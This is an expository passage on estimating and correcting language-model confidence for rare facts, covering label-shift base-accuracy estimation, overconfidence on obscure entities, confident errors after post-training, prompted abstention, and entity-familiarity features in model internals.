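Whether a change counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what x includes. If x is the full text of the question and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, x determines whether that answer is right, so p(y | x) cannot change and any shift is covariate shift. But a single score discards most of the text, so the probability that an answer is right given its score can still change. For example, a score of 0.80 may come mainly from birth-year questions in one stratum and from record-label questions in the other. A predictor that also receives the relation and the entity's popularity could in principle distinguish these cases, but it would need labelled examples from both strata to learn how.

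### Estimating base accuracy without labels

The odds correction needs b′, the base accuracy on rare questions. The obvious way to find b′ is to grade a sample of answers. If the right answers aren't available, it may still be possible to estimate b′ from the predictor's scores. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) treats calibration, estimating class shares and predicting accuracy under shift as related problems. For a knowledge predictor, the last two problems partly overlap, because the share of known questions is the language model's own accuracy.

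The simplest method uses the threshold's acceptance rates. Let t be the share of known questions it accepts and f the share of unknown ones, both measured on labelled popular questions. Let a be the share of all rare questions it accepts, which requires no labels. Under label shift,

a = b′ × t + (1 − b′) × f

and therefore

b′ = (a − f) / (t − f)

In the example, 375 of 2,000 rare questions pass the threshold, so a is 0.1875. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.15, b′ is 0.0375/0.75 = 0.05, which is correct. Saerens and colleagues call this the confusion matrix method and treat it as standard. Lipton and colleagues use a slightly different form of the same equation and prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow. The method works even if the predictor is biased or uncalibrated, as long as it accepts known and unknown questions at different rates.

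Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, which uses the probabilities themselves and doesn't need a threshold. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general procedure for estimating quantities when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the labels. The method works as follows:

1. Start with the base accuracy on popular questions as the estimate of b′.
2. Use the odds correction to adjust the probability for each rare question.
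3. Take the average of the adjusted probabilities as the new estimate of b′.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the predictor has only two outputs, both calibrated on popular questions: 0.86 for the questions accepted above and 0.11 for those rejected. On the rare questions, the first average is about 25%. This is well below the original 50%, because the threshold accepts fewer of them, but still five times too high. The next rounds give 15%, 12% and 9%, and the estimate approaches 5% over the following dozen or so rounds.

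Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class, then applied it to test sets of 1,000 cases, with one class making up 10% to 90% of each set. These are the averages over ten runs for three of the nine test conditions.

| True share | EM estimate | Confusion matrix estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
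| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

The EM and confusion matrix methods both detected most of the change, but their estimates were too close to the training set's 50%. For a knowledge predictor, this would make the correction too weak. If the true base accuracy were 10%, a predicted probability of 0.80 should be corrected to 0.31. The EM estimate would lower it only to 0.41, and the confusion matrix estimate only to 0.47.

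The errors were larger when the network had less training data. With 50 training cases per class and a true share of 20%, the estimates on test sets of 1,000 cases averaged 24.9% and 28.5%. The results were mixed on three medical datasets, where the true share was again 20%. The EM estimates were 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, and the confusion matrix estimates were 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%.

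All these tests favoured the methods. Saerens and colleagues selected the cases in each test set by class, so label shift held by design. Lipton and colleagues also simulated label shift, using images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Neither paper tested groups that differ in something like popularity.

### When the estimate fails

Sampling error can be large when base accuracy is low. With 400 unlabelled rare questions, the 5% estimate in the example has a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points either way, even if t and f are known exactly. With 10,000 questions, the margin is about one point. Saerens and colleagues found that the size of the test set had little effect on their estimates, but they reported averages over ten runs, which don't show how far a single estimate can be from the true value.

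A predictor that hardly separates known from unknown questions makes this much worse. The formula divides by t − f, so any error in a grows as the two rates get closer, and the formula has no solution when they are equal. But a developer would most want outside information about base accuracy when the predictor is weak.

The mix of labels in the popular set also matters. Lipton and colleagues require it to contain every class and recommend equal numbers of each where possible. If a model answers 95% of the popular questions correctly, only one in 20 examples is labelled unknown, and the estimate of f depends on those few.

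The EM method also needs well-calibrated probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that, on a standard set of small images, ordinary temperature scaling left a systematic bias in which the average predicted probability of each class did not match that class's true share, even on data from the same distribution. A version that also corrected this bias did significantly better.

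More data will not correct the estimate if the label shift assumption is false. Suppose that base accuracy is 5% but the threshold accepts 20% of unknown rare questions instead of the 15% measured on popular ones. It then accepts 23.5% of all rare questions, and the formula gives a base accuracy of 11%, more than twice the true value. If it accepts only 10% of unknown rare questions, the formula gives −1%. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero when they retrain a classifier, but for a knowledge predictor a negative estimate is a useful warning that either the sample is too small or the assumption is wrong.

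They also describe a way to test the label shift assumption by reweighting the popular questions. In the example, known popular questions would get a weight of 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 and unknown ones 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. If label shift holds, the weighted popular questions should have the same distribution of features as the unlabelled rare ones, apart from sampling error. Full hidden states would probably differ simply because the names are different, so it is more sensible to compare the distributions of scores.

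An estimate can pass the test and still be wrong. Tasche (2023) explains that estimating class shares from unlabelled data has no unique solution without an assumption about what stays fixed, because different joint distributions of inputs and labels can have the same distribution of inputs. For example, an acceptance rate of 18.75% fits a base accuracy of 5% with t = 0.90 and f = 0.15, but it also fits a base accuracy of 20% if, on rare questions, t is 0.50 and f is about 0.11. Distinguishing between these two cases requires labelled rare questions.

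### Reversion to a constant

Label shift explains how to interpret scores when their distributions within each class stay the same. It does not cover what a predictor outputs when its input is unlike anything in its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that neural networks' outputs on such inputs often drift towards a constant rather than becoming erratic.

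The constant is close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss if the network must ignore its input. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, this output is each class's share of the training labels. If 90% of the training images showed cats and 10% showed dogs, the network's prediction for a very unfamiliar image would tend towards 90% cat and 10% dog.

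They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, and tested them on shifted versions such as blurred photographs, sketches and reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the original network's outputs were to the constant. The evidence is thinner for text than for images, because only one dataset was text and the researchers kept only the misclassified reviews in its shifted test set to make the shift larger.

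They attribute the drift to how a signal passes through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, called a bias. Training adapts the weights to the directions in which the training inputs vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so less of it gets through, and the signal weakens further at each layer until little remains near the output except the biases. In the networks they examined, the biases alone gave an output close to the optimal constant. They also proved a version of this result for a simplified class of networks.

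The pattern has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a digit classifier moved its outputs away from the constant. The same happened when speckled noise was added to photographs given to a network that estimates people's ages. It gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes a broader class of exceptions, in which a network continues the last straight-line trend it learned and its output grows without limit. Probabilities cannot grow without limit, and the paper argues that a constant is in some ways more dangerous than such growth because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion.

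What follows for knowledge predictors is inference, since Kang, Setlur and colleagues did not test probes on the hidden states of language models. A common kind of probe, logistic regression, computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where h is the hidden state, w a vector of learned weights and c a learned constant. If the hidden state for an unfamiliar entity has little component along w, then w · h is close to zero and the output depends mostly on c. Suppose the training questions were mostly about famous people and the model knew the answers to 90% of them. If the probe reverted to its training average, it would give unfamiliar questions a probability of about 0.90. With a base accuracy of 5%, it would be overconfident by 85 percentage points.

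The EM method would also fail under full reversion. If every rare question gets 0.90, the first average equals the starting estimate of 0.90, so the procedure stops at once and returns an unchanged base accuracy. With the confusion matrix method, the problem would at least be visible. Given the acceptance rates used earlier and a cut-off below 0.90, every question would pass, and the formula would give an impossible base accuracy of 113%. If someone supplied the true base accuracy of 5%, the odds correction would change every 0.90 to 0.05. The average would then be right, but the AUROC would be 0.5 because every question would still have the same probability.

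A probe's output may not move toward the training average on rare facts, for three reasons. A linear probe has no later layers in which the signal can fade. Its constant c gives the training average only under certain conditions, such as when the hidden states average zero and the weights are small. And rare names may still be a familiar kind of input, because the language model has processed huge numbers of them. It may respond to them with a distinctive hidden state far along the probe's "unknown" direction. The output would then fall well below the training average, much as the noisy photographs moved the age estimates away from their constant.

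### When a predictor underrates rare facts

A predictor's probabilities can also be too low, as P(IK)'s mostly were on new kinds of task. The closest evidence on rare facts comes from fine-tuned language models.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that when a fine-tuned model faces an unfamiliar question, it falls back on the labels of the fine-tuning examples that were unfamiliar to it, rather than on the average of all its fine-tuning data. During fine-tuning, the model can use what it learned in pretraining to connect familiar questions with their labels. It has little such knowledge about unfamiliar questions, so the best it can do is learn which labels they usually have.

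In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to judge whether the answer to a question was correct. They measured unfamiliarity on TriviaQA by sampling 12 answers from the original model and counting the wrong ones. They used two versions of the training data that differed only in the unfamiliar examples. In both, half of the familiar examples had correct answers. The model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions approached 1 when all the unfamiliar training examples had correct answers, and 0 when they all had wrong answers. The same happened with multiple-choice questions.

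This model judged a supplied answer, whereas many knowledge predictors receive only the question. If the result carries over, a fine-tuned predictor's default prediction for unfamiliar entities would depend on the few obscure ones in its training data. Those examples would mostly be labeled "wrong", because the labels grade the language model's own answers, and it usually fails on obscure entities. The predictor could then learn to give a low probability to anything unfamiliar, even if the language model answered 90% of the training questions correctly.

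In the extreme case, such a predictor gives a low probability to every question about an unfamiliar name. GPT-3 answered 19% of the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions correctly, or about 760 of them. A predictor that gave each of the 4,000 questions a probability of 0.02 would be underconfident by 17 percentage points. A system that relied on it would abstain on those 760 questions, or spend time retrieving documents for them, even though the model could answer them correctly without retrieval.

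Underconfidence on rare facts is easy to miss because the signed calibration gap (mean predicted probability minus accuracy) cannot fall far below zero when base accuracy is low. At a base accuracy of 5%, a predictor can be overconfident by up to 95 percentage points but underconfident by at most 5. If it gives every rare question a probability of 0.01, the gap is only −0.04, even though the system abstains on every rare fact the model knows.

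## How a model's confidence changes as facts get rarer

As facts get rarer, a model's confidence may fall more slowly than its accuracy, so a raw confidence signal can mislead even though nobody fitted it to popular facts.

### Films, songs and basketball players

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, compared the two on three sets of questions made from Wikidata. The questions ask who directed a film (10,964 questions), who performed a song (2,157) and in which city a basketball player was born (13,309). The first version of the paper covered ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, and a later version added three sizes of Qwen2.5. All six are instruction-tuned models. A model's confidence is the average probability of the T tokens in its answer:

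confidence = (1/T) × Σ P(token | question and earlier tokens)

Each cell below gives accuracy, mean confidence and the signed calibration gap. Accuracy and confidence are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94.2 / 98.6 / +4.4 | 71.9 / 94.7 / +22.8 | 35.0 / 79.1 / +44.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.5 / 90.4 / +18.9 | 36.4 / 79.0 / +42.6 | 13.4 / 60.1 / +46.7 |
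| Qwen2 7B | 40.1 / 81.7 / +41.6 | 25.5 / 77.7 / +52.2 | 9.8 / 74.8 / +65.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.0 / 75.4 / +54.4 | 11.7 / 78.8 / +67.1 | 4.2 / 78.6 / +74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46.9 / 87.7 / +40.8 | 24.7 / 86.5 / +61.8 | 7.4 / 82.1 / +74.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 43.7 / 87.7 / +44.0 | 18.5 / 84.4 / +65.9 | 7.8 / 79.7 / +71.9 |

Every model was overconfident on every set, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened at each step from films to songs to basketball. Llama 3 8B came closest to adjusting, but its confidence fell by only 30 points between films and basketball, while its accuracy fell by 58. Qwen2.5 7B was slightly more confident about basketball players than about films, although it got only 4% of the basketball questions right.

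Averaging token probabilities probably explains part of this. Once a model has produced the first token of a name, the remaining tokens are often nearly certain. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the last two each have a probability of 0.99. If the probability of the first token falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the average falls only from 0.96 to 0.76. The product of the three, which Jiang and colleagues used, falls from 0.88 to 0.29. The average is therefore higher than the model's confidence in which name to give, and it changes less when that confidence falls.

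Each of the three sets also uses a different relation, so they differ in more than subject popularity. Ni and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity. When ChatGPT answered correctly, the median subject popularity was 22 for films, 10 for songs and 9 for basketball players. When it answered incorrectly, the medians were 18, 7 and 7. Songs and players are therefore about equally obscure, yet ChatGPT's accuracy was 37 points lower on the players. They differ much more in pair frequency, the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the right answer. For songs, the median was 17 when ChatGPT was right and 7 when it was wrong. For players, it was 3 and 1. The widening gap between songs and basketball is therefore better evidence about rarely recorded pairs than about obscure subjects.

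Correlations within each set avoid the change of relation. In the first version of the paper, subject popularity correlated more strongly with confidence than with accuracy in seven of nine cases (three models on three sets). This is weaker evidence than it seems that fame raises a model's confidence more than its knowledge, because the comparison favours confidence. A single answer is either right or wrong, while confidence can take any value. If popularity has no ties, its rank correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome cannot exceed √(3a(1 − a)), where a is the accuracy. This limit is 0.40 for ChatGPT on films and 0.59 for Llama 3 8B on basketball players, whereas the limit for confidence is 1.

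### Whether models judge themselves better on popular facts

The first version also concluded that models perceive the limits of their knowledge better when the facts are popular. It scored each answer by how close the confidence was to the outcome:

alignment = 1 − |correctness − confidence|

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has accuracy a and always has the same confidence c, its mean alignment is a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c). Mean alignment therefore rises with accuracy whenever c is above 0.5, even though the model's confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

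| Accuracy | Mean alignment, confidence always 0.80 | Mean alignment, confidence equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.82 |

In the middle column, alignment falls by more than half from the first row to the last, but the model's confidence stays the same. A positive correlation between alignment and popularity may therefore arise only because the model is right more often about popular facts, so it does not show that the model's confidence is more accurate on those facts.

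The measure also rewards overconfidence. At an accuracy of 70%, a constant confidence of 0.80 scores better than the calibrated 0.70, and a constant confidence of 1.00 scores best, at 0.70. The Brier score avoids this problem because it squares the difference, which makes the true success rate the best constant confidence. For Qwen2 on basketball players, the first version reported the correlation between alignment and subject popularity as 0.126 in one table and −0.126 in another, so its sign is unclear.

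The later version of the paper redefined alignment as accuracy at predicting whether an answer is right. The prediction is "right" when confidence is above a threshold chosen on training data and "wrong" when it is below. This accuracy too depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. Raw confidence scored 77.1% after Ni and colleagues evened out the most lopsided sets and 86.3% on the original mix, although it ranked the answers about equally well in both cases (AUROC 0.839 and 0.836). The original mix was easier because most answers in several of the sets were wrong, so a prediction of "wrong" was usually correct.

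The models' average confidence is further above their accuracy on the question sets where they know less. AUROC would show whether confidence also gets worse at ranking answers as subjects become more obscure, but only if it were calculated separately for each popularity stratum within one relation.

### Popular wrong answers

A model might be overconfident about obscure subjects because it gives a famous name in place of the right one. Ni and colleagues tested this by comparing the popularity of each wrong answer with that of the right answer. Across the five open models, the wrong answer was more popular in 44% to 64% of errors on films and songs, and in 69% to 79% of errors on basketball players.

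Only the basketball figures are clearly above chance. If a model picked a wrong director at random from the same pool as the right one, the wrong director would be more popular about half the time. On films, ChatGPT's wrong answers tended to be less popular than the right answers to the same questions, with a median popularity of 5 compared with 21. The medians for wrong and right answers were 39 and 31.5 on songs, and 186 and 75 on basketball players.

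Questions about birthplaces probably encourage this kind of guessing, because large cities produce many players and a well-known city is a sensible guess when the model doesn't know the answer. ChatGPT gave 8,667 wrong birthplaces, but only about 13% were distinct. For films, where no single director is a good guess, 79% of its wrong answers were distinct.

This complicates the finding by Abdallah and colleagues, described earlier, that some models do worse on multiple-choice questions when the wrong options are more popular than the right one. The two studies used different tasks, however. A model answering a multiple-choice question only has to compare the famous names it is given, while a model answering an open question has to produce a name itself, and may give an obscure one, someone connected with the film in another role, or somebody who does not exist. Ni and colleagues gave a popularity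 of zero to names they could not find, which may partly explain the low median popularity of the wrong directors ChatGPT named.

The designs also support different conclusions. Abdallah and colleagues changed only the wrong options, so the more popular wrong options caused the fall in accuracy. Ni and colleagues observed the errors models made, and they acknowledge that their results are correlations. Famous options can therefore attract models in multiple-choice questions without this attraction explaining most errors in open questions. Questions about birthplaces fall in between, since a limited number of large cities act almost like a list of options.

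Ni and colleagues found that when ChatGPT answered wrongly, its confidence rose with the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the wrong answer. They used partial correlations, which measure the link between confidence and one kind of popularity while holding the others fixed. The correlation was 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs. It was weaker for the open models, between 0.18 and 0.27 for films and between 0.14 and 0.46 for songs. It didn't weaken with size in the Qwen2.5 family, where the film correlations were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.23 for the 7B, 14B and 32B models.

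For basketball players the link disappeared, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.04 for the three models tested. Ni and colleagues suggest that differences in the count hardly matter because so few articles mention a player together with any city. A strong association between the subject and a wrong answer can therefore help explain misplaced confidence about films and songs, but not why the models remained 60% to 80% confident about players' birthplaces.

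### Correcting confidence with popularity counts

Researchers can also use popularity to correct a model's confidence. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer is right from the language model's confidence and up to three popularity measures: the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the generated answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. None of these measures requires the right answer, but the last two are available only after the model has answered. The figures below are percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the six models.

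| Information used | Films | Songs | Basketball players | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 81.9 | 80.7 | 68.7 | 77.1 |
| Pair count | 87.6 | 87.3 | 62.0 | 79.0 |
| Confidence and pair count | 89.5 | 88.4 | 69.9 | 82.6 |
| Confidence and all three measures | 91.4 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
| Confidence and the model's own popularity estimates | 83.5 | 83.6 | 70.0 | 79.0 |

The first version of the paper reported almost the same improvement for its three models, from 78.4% to 83.7%.

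Whenever a model's accuracy on a question set was below 25% or above 75%, the researchers deleted questions from the larger class until right and wrong answers were equally common. Llama 3 8B, for example, gets about 87% of the basketball questions wrong. Always predicting "wrong" would be correct 87% of the time on the original set, well above the scores in the table, but only 50% of the time on the balanced set. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original mix, and adding the pair count raised the average score from 86.3% to 89.7%. Judging from the models' accuracies, the best constant guess for each model and set would average about 77% there, so the gain is real in both experiments.

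Most of the improvement in calibration came from having labels, not from popularity. On the balanced sets, a network that received only the confidence reduced the ECE from 0.356 to 0.052. Adding the pair count reduced it only slightly further, to 0.050, but improved ranking, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

The pair count works partly because it roughly checks the answer against Wikipedia. If no article mentions a film together with the director the model named, the answer is probably wrong, whatever the model's internal state. For films, the open models' right answers had a median pair count between 11 and 24, while their wrong answers had a median of 0 or 1. When Ni and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia counts with the model's own popularity estimates, most of the gain disappeared.

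The same check is weakest on rare pairs. For birthplaces, Llama 3's median pair count was 4 for right answers and 1 for wrong ones, and Qwen2's was 3 and 2. With the counts so close, the average improvement was smallest on basketball players, where the models are most overconfident. It was only about three points there, compared with nearly ten on films.

None of these results shows what happens when a predictor trained on popular facts is tested on rare ones. The researchers split each set in half at random, so the training and test questions had the same mix of subjects. Balancing also removed much of the difference in base accuracy that makes calibration fail.

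A transfer experiment in the later version comes closer. The researchers fitted the network on one set, tested it on another for the same model, and averaged the results over all 36 combinations. They kept the original mix of right and wrong answers.

| Information used | ECE, same set | ECE, different set | AUROC, same set | AUROC, different set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.031 | 0.137 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
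| Confidence and pair count | 0.041 | 0.147 | 0.876 | 0.845 |

Calibration error rose about fourfold, while AUROC fell only slightly. With confidence as the only input, a stable AUROC is almost automatic, because a network that rescales one number mostly preserves its order. The second row, which adds the pair count, is more informative. The pair count still improved ranking after the question set changed, though most of the benefit was lost, and it did nothing to protect calibration.

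A change in base accuracy would produce this result, but the experiment can't isolate that effect. The relation changes too, and the averages combine moves towards rarer facts with moves towards more popular ones. A separate result for the move from films to basketball players would be more relevant, and fitting and testing on different popularity strata within one set would be better still.

### Confident errors after post-training

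The models in the previous experiments had all been through post-training, which turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined whether this stage contributes to the overconfidence. They asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was at least 0.95. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

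| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Wrong share of confident answers, base | Wrong share of confident answers, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning. Those multiples exaggerate the loss of reliability, because the tuned models gave more confident answers overall, both right and wrong. The share of confident answers that are wrong is more useful for setting a threshold. Among answers given with a confidence of 0.95 or more, at most about 5% should be wrong. Only the base models met that standard.

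The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. In one table, Mistral 7B's accuracy falls from 52% to 42% after tuning. In another, it rises from 29% to 38% on PopQA and from 45% to 60% on TriviaQA. Both tables show a large increase in Mistral's confident errors, but the counts differ. The second table has 63 before tuning and 1,630 after.

Comparing successive versions of one model shows more clearly when the change happens. Tülu 3 is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further in three stages. The first stage teaches the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), the second uses pairs of better and worse answers (preference optimisation), and the third rewards answers that a program verifies as correct. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258, 621 and 852 after the three stages. Confident correct answers also increased, from 6.5%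 to 24.6% of all questions, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less steeply, from 4% to 13%. Answer length barely changed between stages, so it does not explain the increase.

Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the models' weights, not to the chat format people normally use. Their own test gives mixed support for this. When they gave the tuned models a bare question without the chat format, the increase, measured from the base model's count, shrank by about half for Mistral 7B, two-thirds for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The base models also saw two worked examples that the bare prompt omitted, so the comparison changed more than the weights. Prompt format clearly matters, and a threshold chosen with one format may not suit another.

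Limiting how strongly preference optimisation could favour the better answer in each pair reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data. After eight passes the reduction was 35%, mainly because ordinary training had made the problem worse by then.

Sampling more answers did not expose many of the confident errors. At a typical sampling temperature of 0.7, Mistral 7B repeated the same wrong answer 68% of the time and Qwen3 8B 72%. Among answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, agreement between ten samples separated right from wrong with an AUROC of only 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen. Methods based on consistency have this weakness, as noted earlier, but the test was severe because it excluded all the answers about which the models were visibly uncertain.

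### How close the model was to the right answer

When a model makes a confident error, it may rank the right answer just below the wrong one or much lower. To check, Huang and colleagues took 500 confident errors from each of two models, ranked every token in the vocabulary by its probability as the first token of the answer, and found the rank of the right answer's first token.

| Model and questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | In the top 100 |
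|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 92% |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 42 | 21% | 65% |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 94% |
| Qwen3 8B, PopQA | 16 | 28% | 81% |

When the model answered wrongly, the right answer was often among its leading candidates on TriviaQA but usually further down on PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects. Confidence was at least 0.95 in all of these errors, so the answer probability does not distinguish errors where the model nearly recalled the fact from those where it probably never learned it.

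The ranks probably overstate how close the models were. A first token may be only a common syllable or a first name, so a high rank for "John" may reflect a different John. The researchers also split each answer into tokens in several ways and kept the best rank.

The comparison uses TriviaQA for popular facts and PopQA for rare ones, but PopQA also includes famous subjects. The questions differ too, since people wrote the TriviaQA questions, which often contain several clues, while each PopQA question is a template with a name inserted. Those clues may explain some of the difference in rank. The researchers also compared confident errors by page views within PopQA and found that they peaked for subjects with 10 to 10,000 views a month. That range is so broad that we learn little from it about how rare a subject must be before the risk of confident errors rises.

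### Stated confidence and the decision to abstain

Many commercial models do not reveal token probabilities, so a developer may have to rely on the confidence a model states. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a prompt alone could make models abstain on the right questions. The prompt asks for a confidence score, tells the model to be truthful and humble and not to make assumptions without evidence, and announces imaginary payoffs of 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for "I don't know".

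When a model abstained, the researchers asked for its best guess anyway so that they could measure two rates. The error capture rate is the share of wrong answers on which the model had first abstained, and the retention rate is the share of right answers it gave without abstaining. The score for abstention quality is the sum of these rates minus 1. A score of 1 means that the model abstains on every question it would get wrong and no others, and 0 means that it abstains equally often on questions it would get right and questions it would get wrong.

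On PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of the questions. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones, for a score of 0.44. Of the answers it gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 53% when the prompt only asked the questions. Llama 3 8B scored 0.49 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.38. A plain threshold on stated confidence did slightly better than the full prompt for GPT-5 mini (0.48) but much worse for Llama (0.28).

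A model could abstain well even when its stated confidence was poorly calibrated. Llama had the highest abstention score of the three models with the full prompt, but its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.45, compared with 0.10 for GPT-5 mini.

Zong and colleagues also compared the most popular third of PopQA's entities with the least popular third, using three prompts. The first gave the payoffs for right and wrong answers, the second added the payoff for abstaining, and the third added the norms. Each step improved abstention quality and reduced the share of wrong answers in both groups. The share of wrong answers fell by more percentage points for rare facts, but there were more errors to remove, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the prompt works better on them. For example, a drop from 80% to 60% is 20 points and a drop from 20% to 15% is five, but both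 are reductions of a quarter.

As with the fixed threshold described earlier, a model can abstain equally well on two groups of questions but give much less reliable answers in one of them. If GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of its wrong answers and kept 81% of its right ones in both groups, 10% of the answers it gave would be wrong in a group where it knew 80% of the facts, and 80% would be wrong in a group where it knew 10%.

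The payoffs do imply a threshold. If a right answer earns α, a wrong answer loses β and abstaining earns γ, then answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above

(β + γ) / (α + β)

With the payoffs above, the threshold for answering is 1.4/2 = 0.70. The rule depends on calibrated probabilities. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.80 on rare facts but only 17% of those answers are right, as in the earlier example of the odds correction. The model answers under the rule and scores an average of 0.17 − 0.83 = −0.66 points, when abstaining would have scored 0.4.

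Models did not follow the rule closely. Without the norms in the prompt, GPT-5 mini abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong and kept 90% of its right answers. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 raised the confidence threshold for answering to 0.994, but the rates barely changed, to 47% and 91%. When the researchers instead raised the reward for abstaining to 40, abstaining became the better choice on every question, because a right answer still earned only 1. The model then abstained on 78% of the questions it would have got wrong, but still gave 68% of its right answers. A developer therefore cannot set the accuracy of a model's answers about rare facts just by stating a penalty in the prompt, and would need to measure the result on labelled rare questions.

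## What probes read when the entity is rare

Answer probabilities and stated confidence are outputs of a model. A probe uses the hidden states behind them, which may carry several kinds of information that help to predict whether an answer is right:

- Familiarity: the model has learned enough about the entity to recognise it.
- Recall: the model is using a stored association with the entity, whether or not it fits the question.
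- Truth: the answer is correct.

The three can differ, but they often coincide for famous people, so a probe trained on famous people may rely on any of them.

| Question and answer | Familiar entity | Association recalled | True answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama's birthplace, answered "Honolulu" | yes | yes | yes |
| Barack Obama's birthplace, answered "Chicago" | yes | yes | no |
| Albert Einstein's primary school, answered with a wrong guess | yes | no | no |
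| An obscure singer's native country, guessed correctly from the name | no | no | yes |

The Chicago example comes from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* Obama worked in Chicago for years, so text often mentions the two together, and a model may use that association even when the question is where he was born. (The paper also gives "studied in Chicago" as a correct use of the association, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

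A probe that responds only to familiarity would give the same high score to the first three answers, two of which are wrong, and a low score to the fourth, which is right. The earlier birth-year questions about A. A. Milne and David Keith are examples of both mistakes.

### How a model recognises a name

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a familiarity signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

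They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large set, each with its own direction in activation space. They scored each feature by how often it was active on the last token of known names, minus how often it was active on the last token of unknown ones. To find general features, they chose those with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. One feature was active on known names, such as LeBron James. Another was active on unknown names, such as "Wilson Brown", and on altered names and titles, such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The best features were in the middle layers.

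To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues added a feature's direction d to the hidden state while the chat version of the model was processing a question:

new state = old state + α × d

where α sets the strength. With the unknown-entity direction added, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a well-known basketball player. With the known-entity direction added, it made up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player about whom it had previously declined to answer. On average, though, the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly.

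The added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state, so these results show that the direction can control refusals, but not how much it normally does. A second experiment gives better evidence of its normal role. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-entity direction. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

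The features also affect recall. Some attention heads in the later layers move facts about the entity from its name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to the name, even a famous one, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. Recognition therefore seems to help control whether the model retrieves anything about the entity, but the answer it retrieves may still be wrong.

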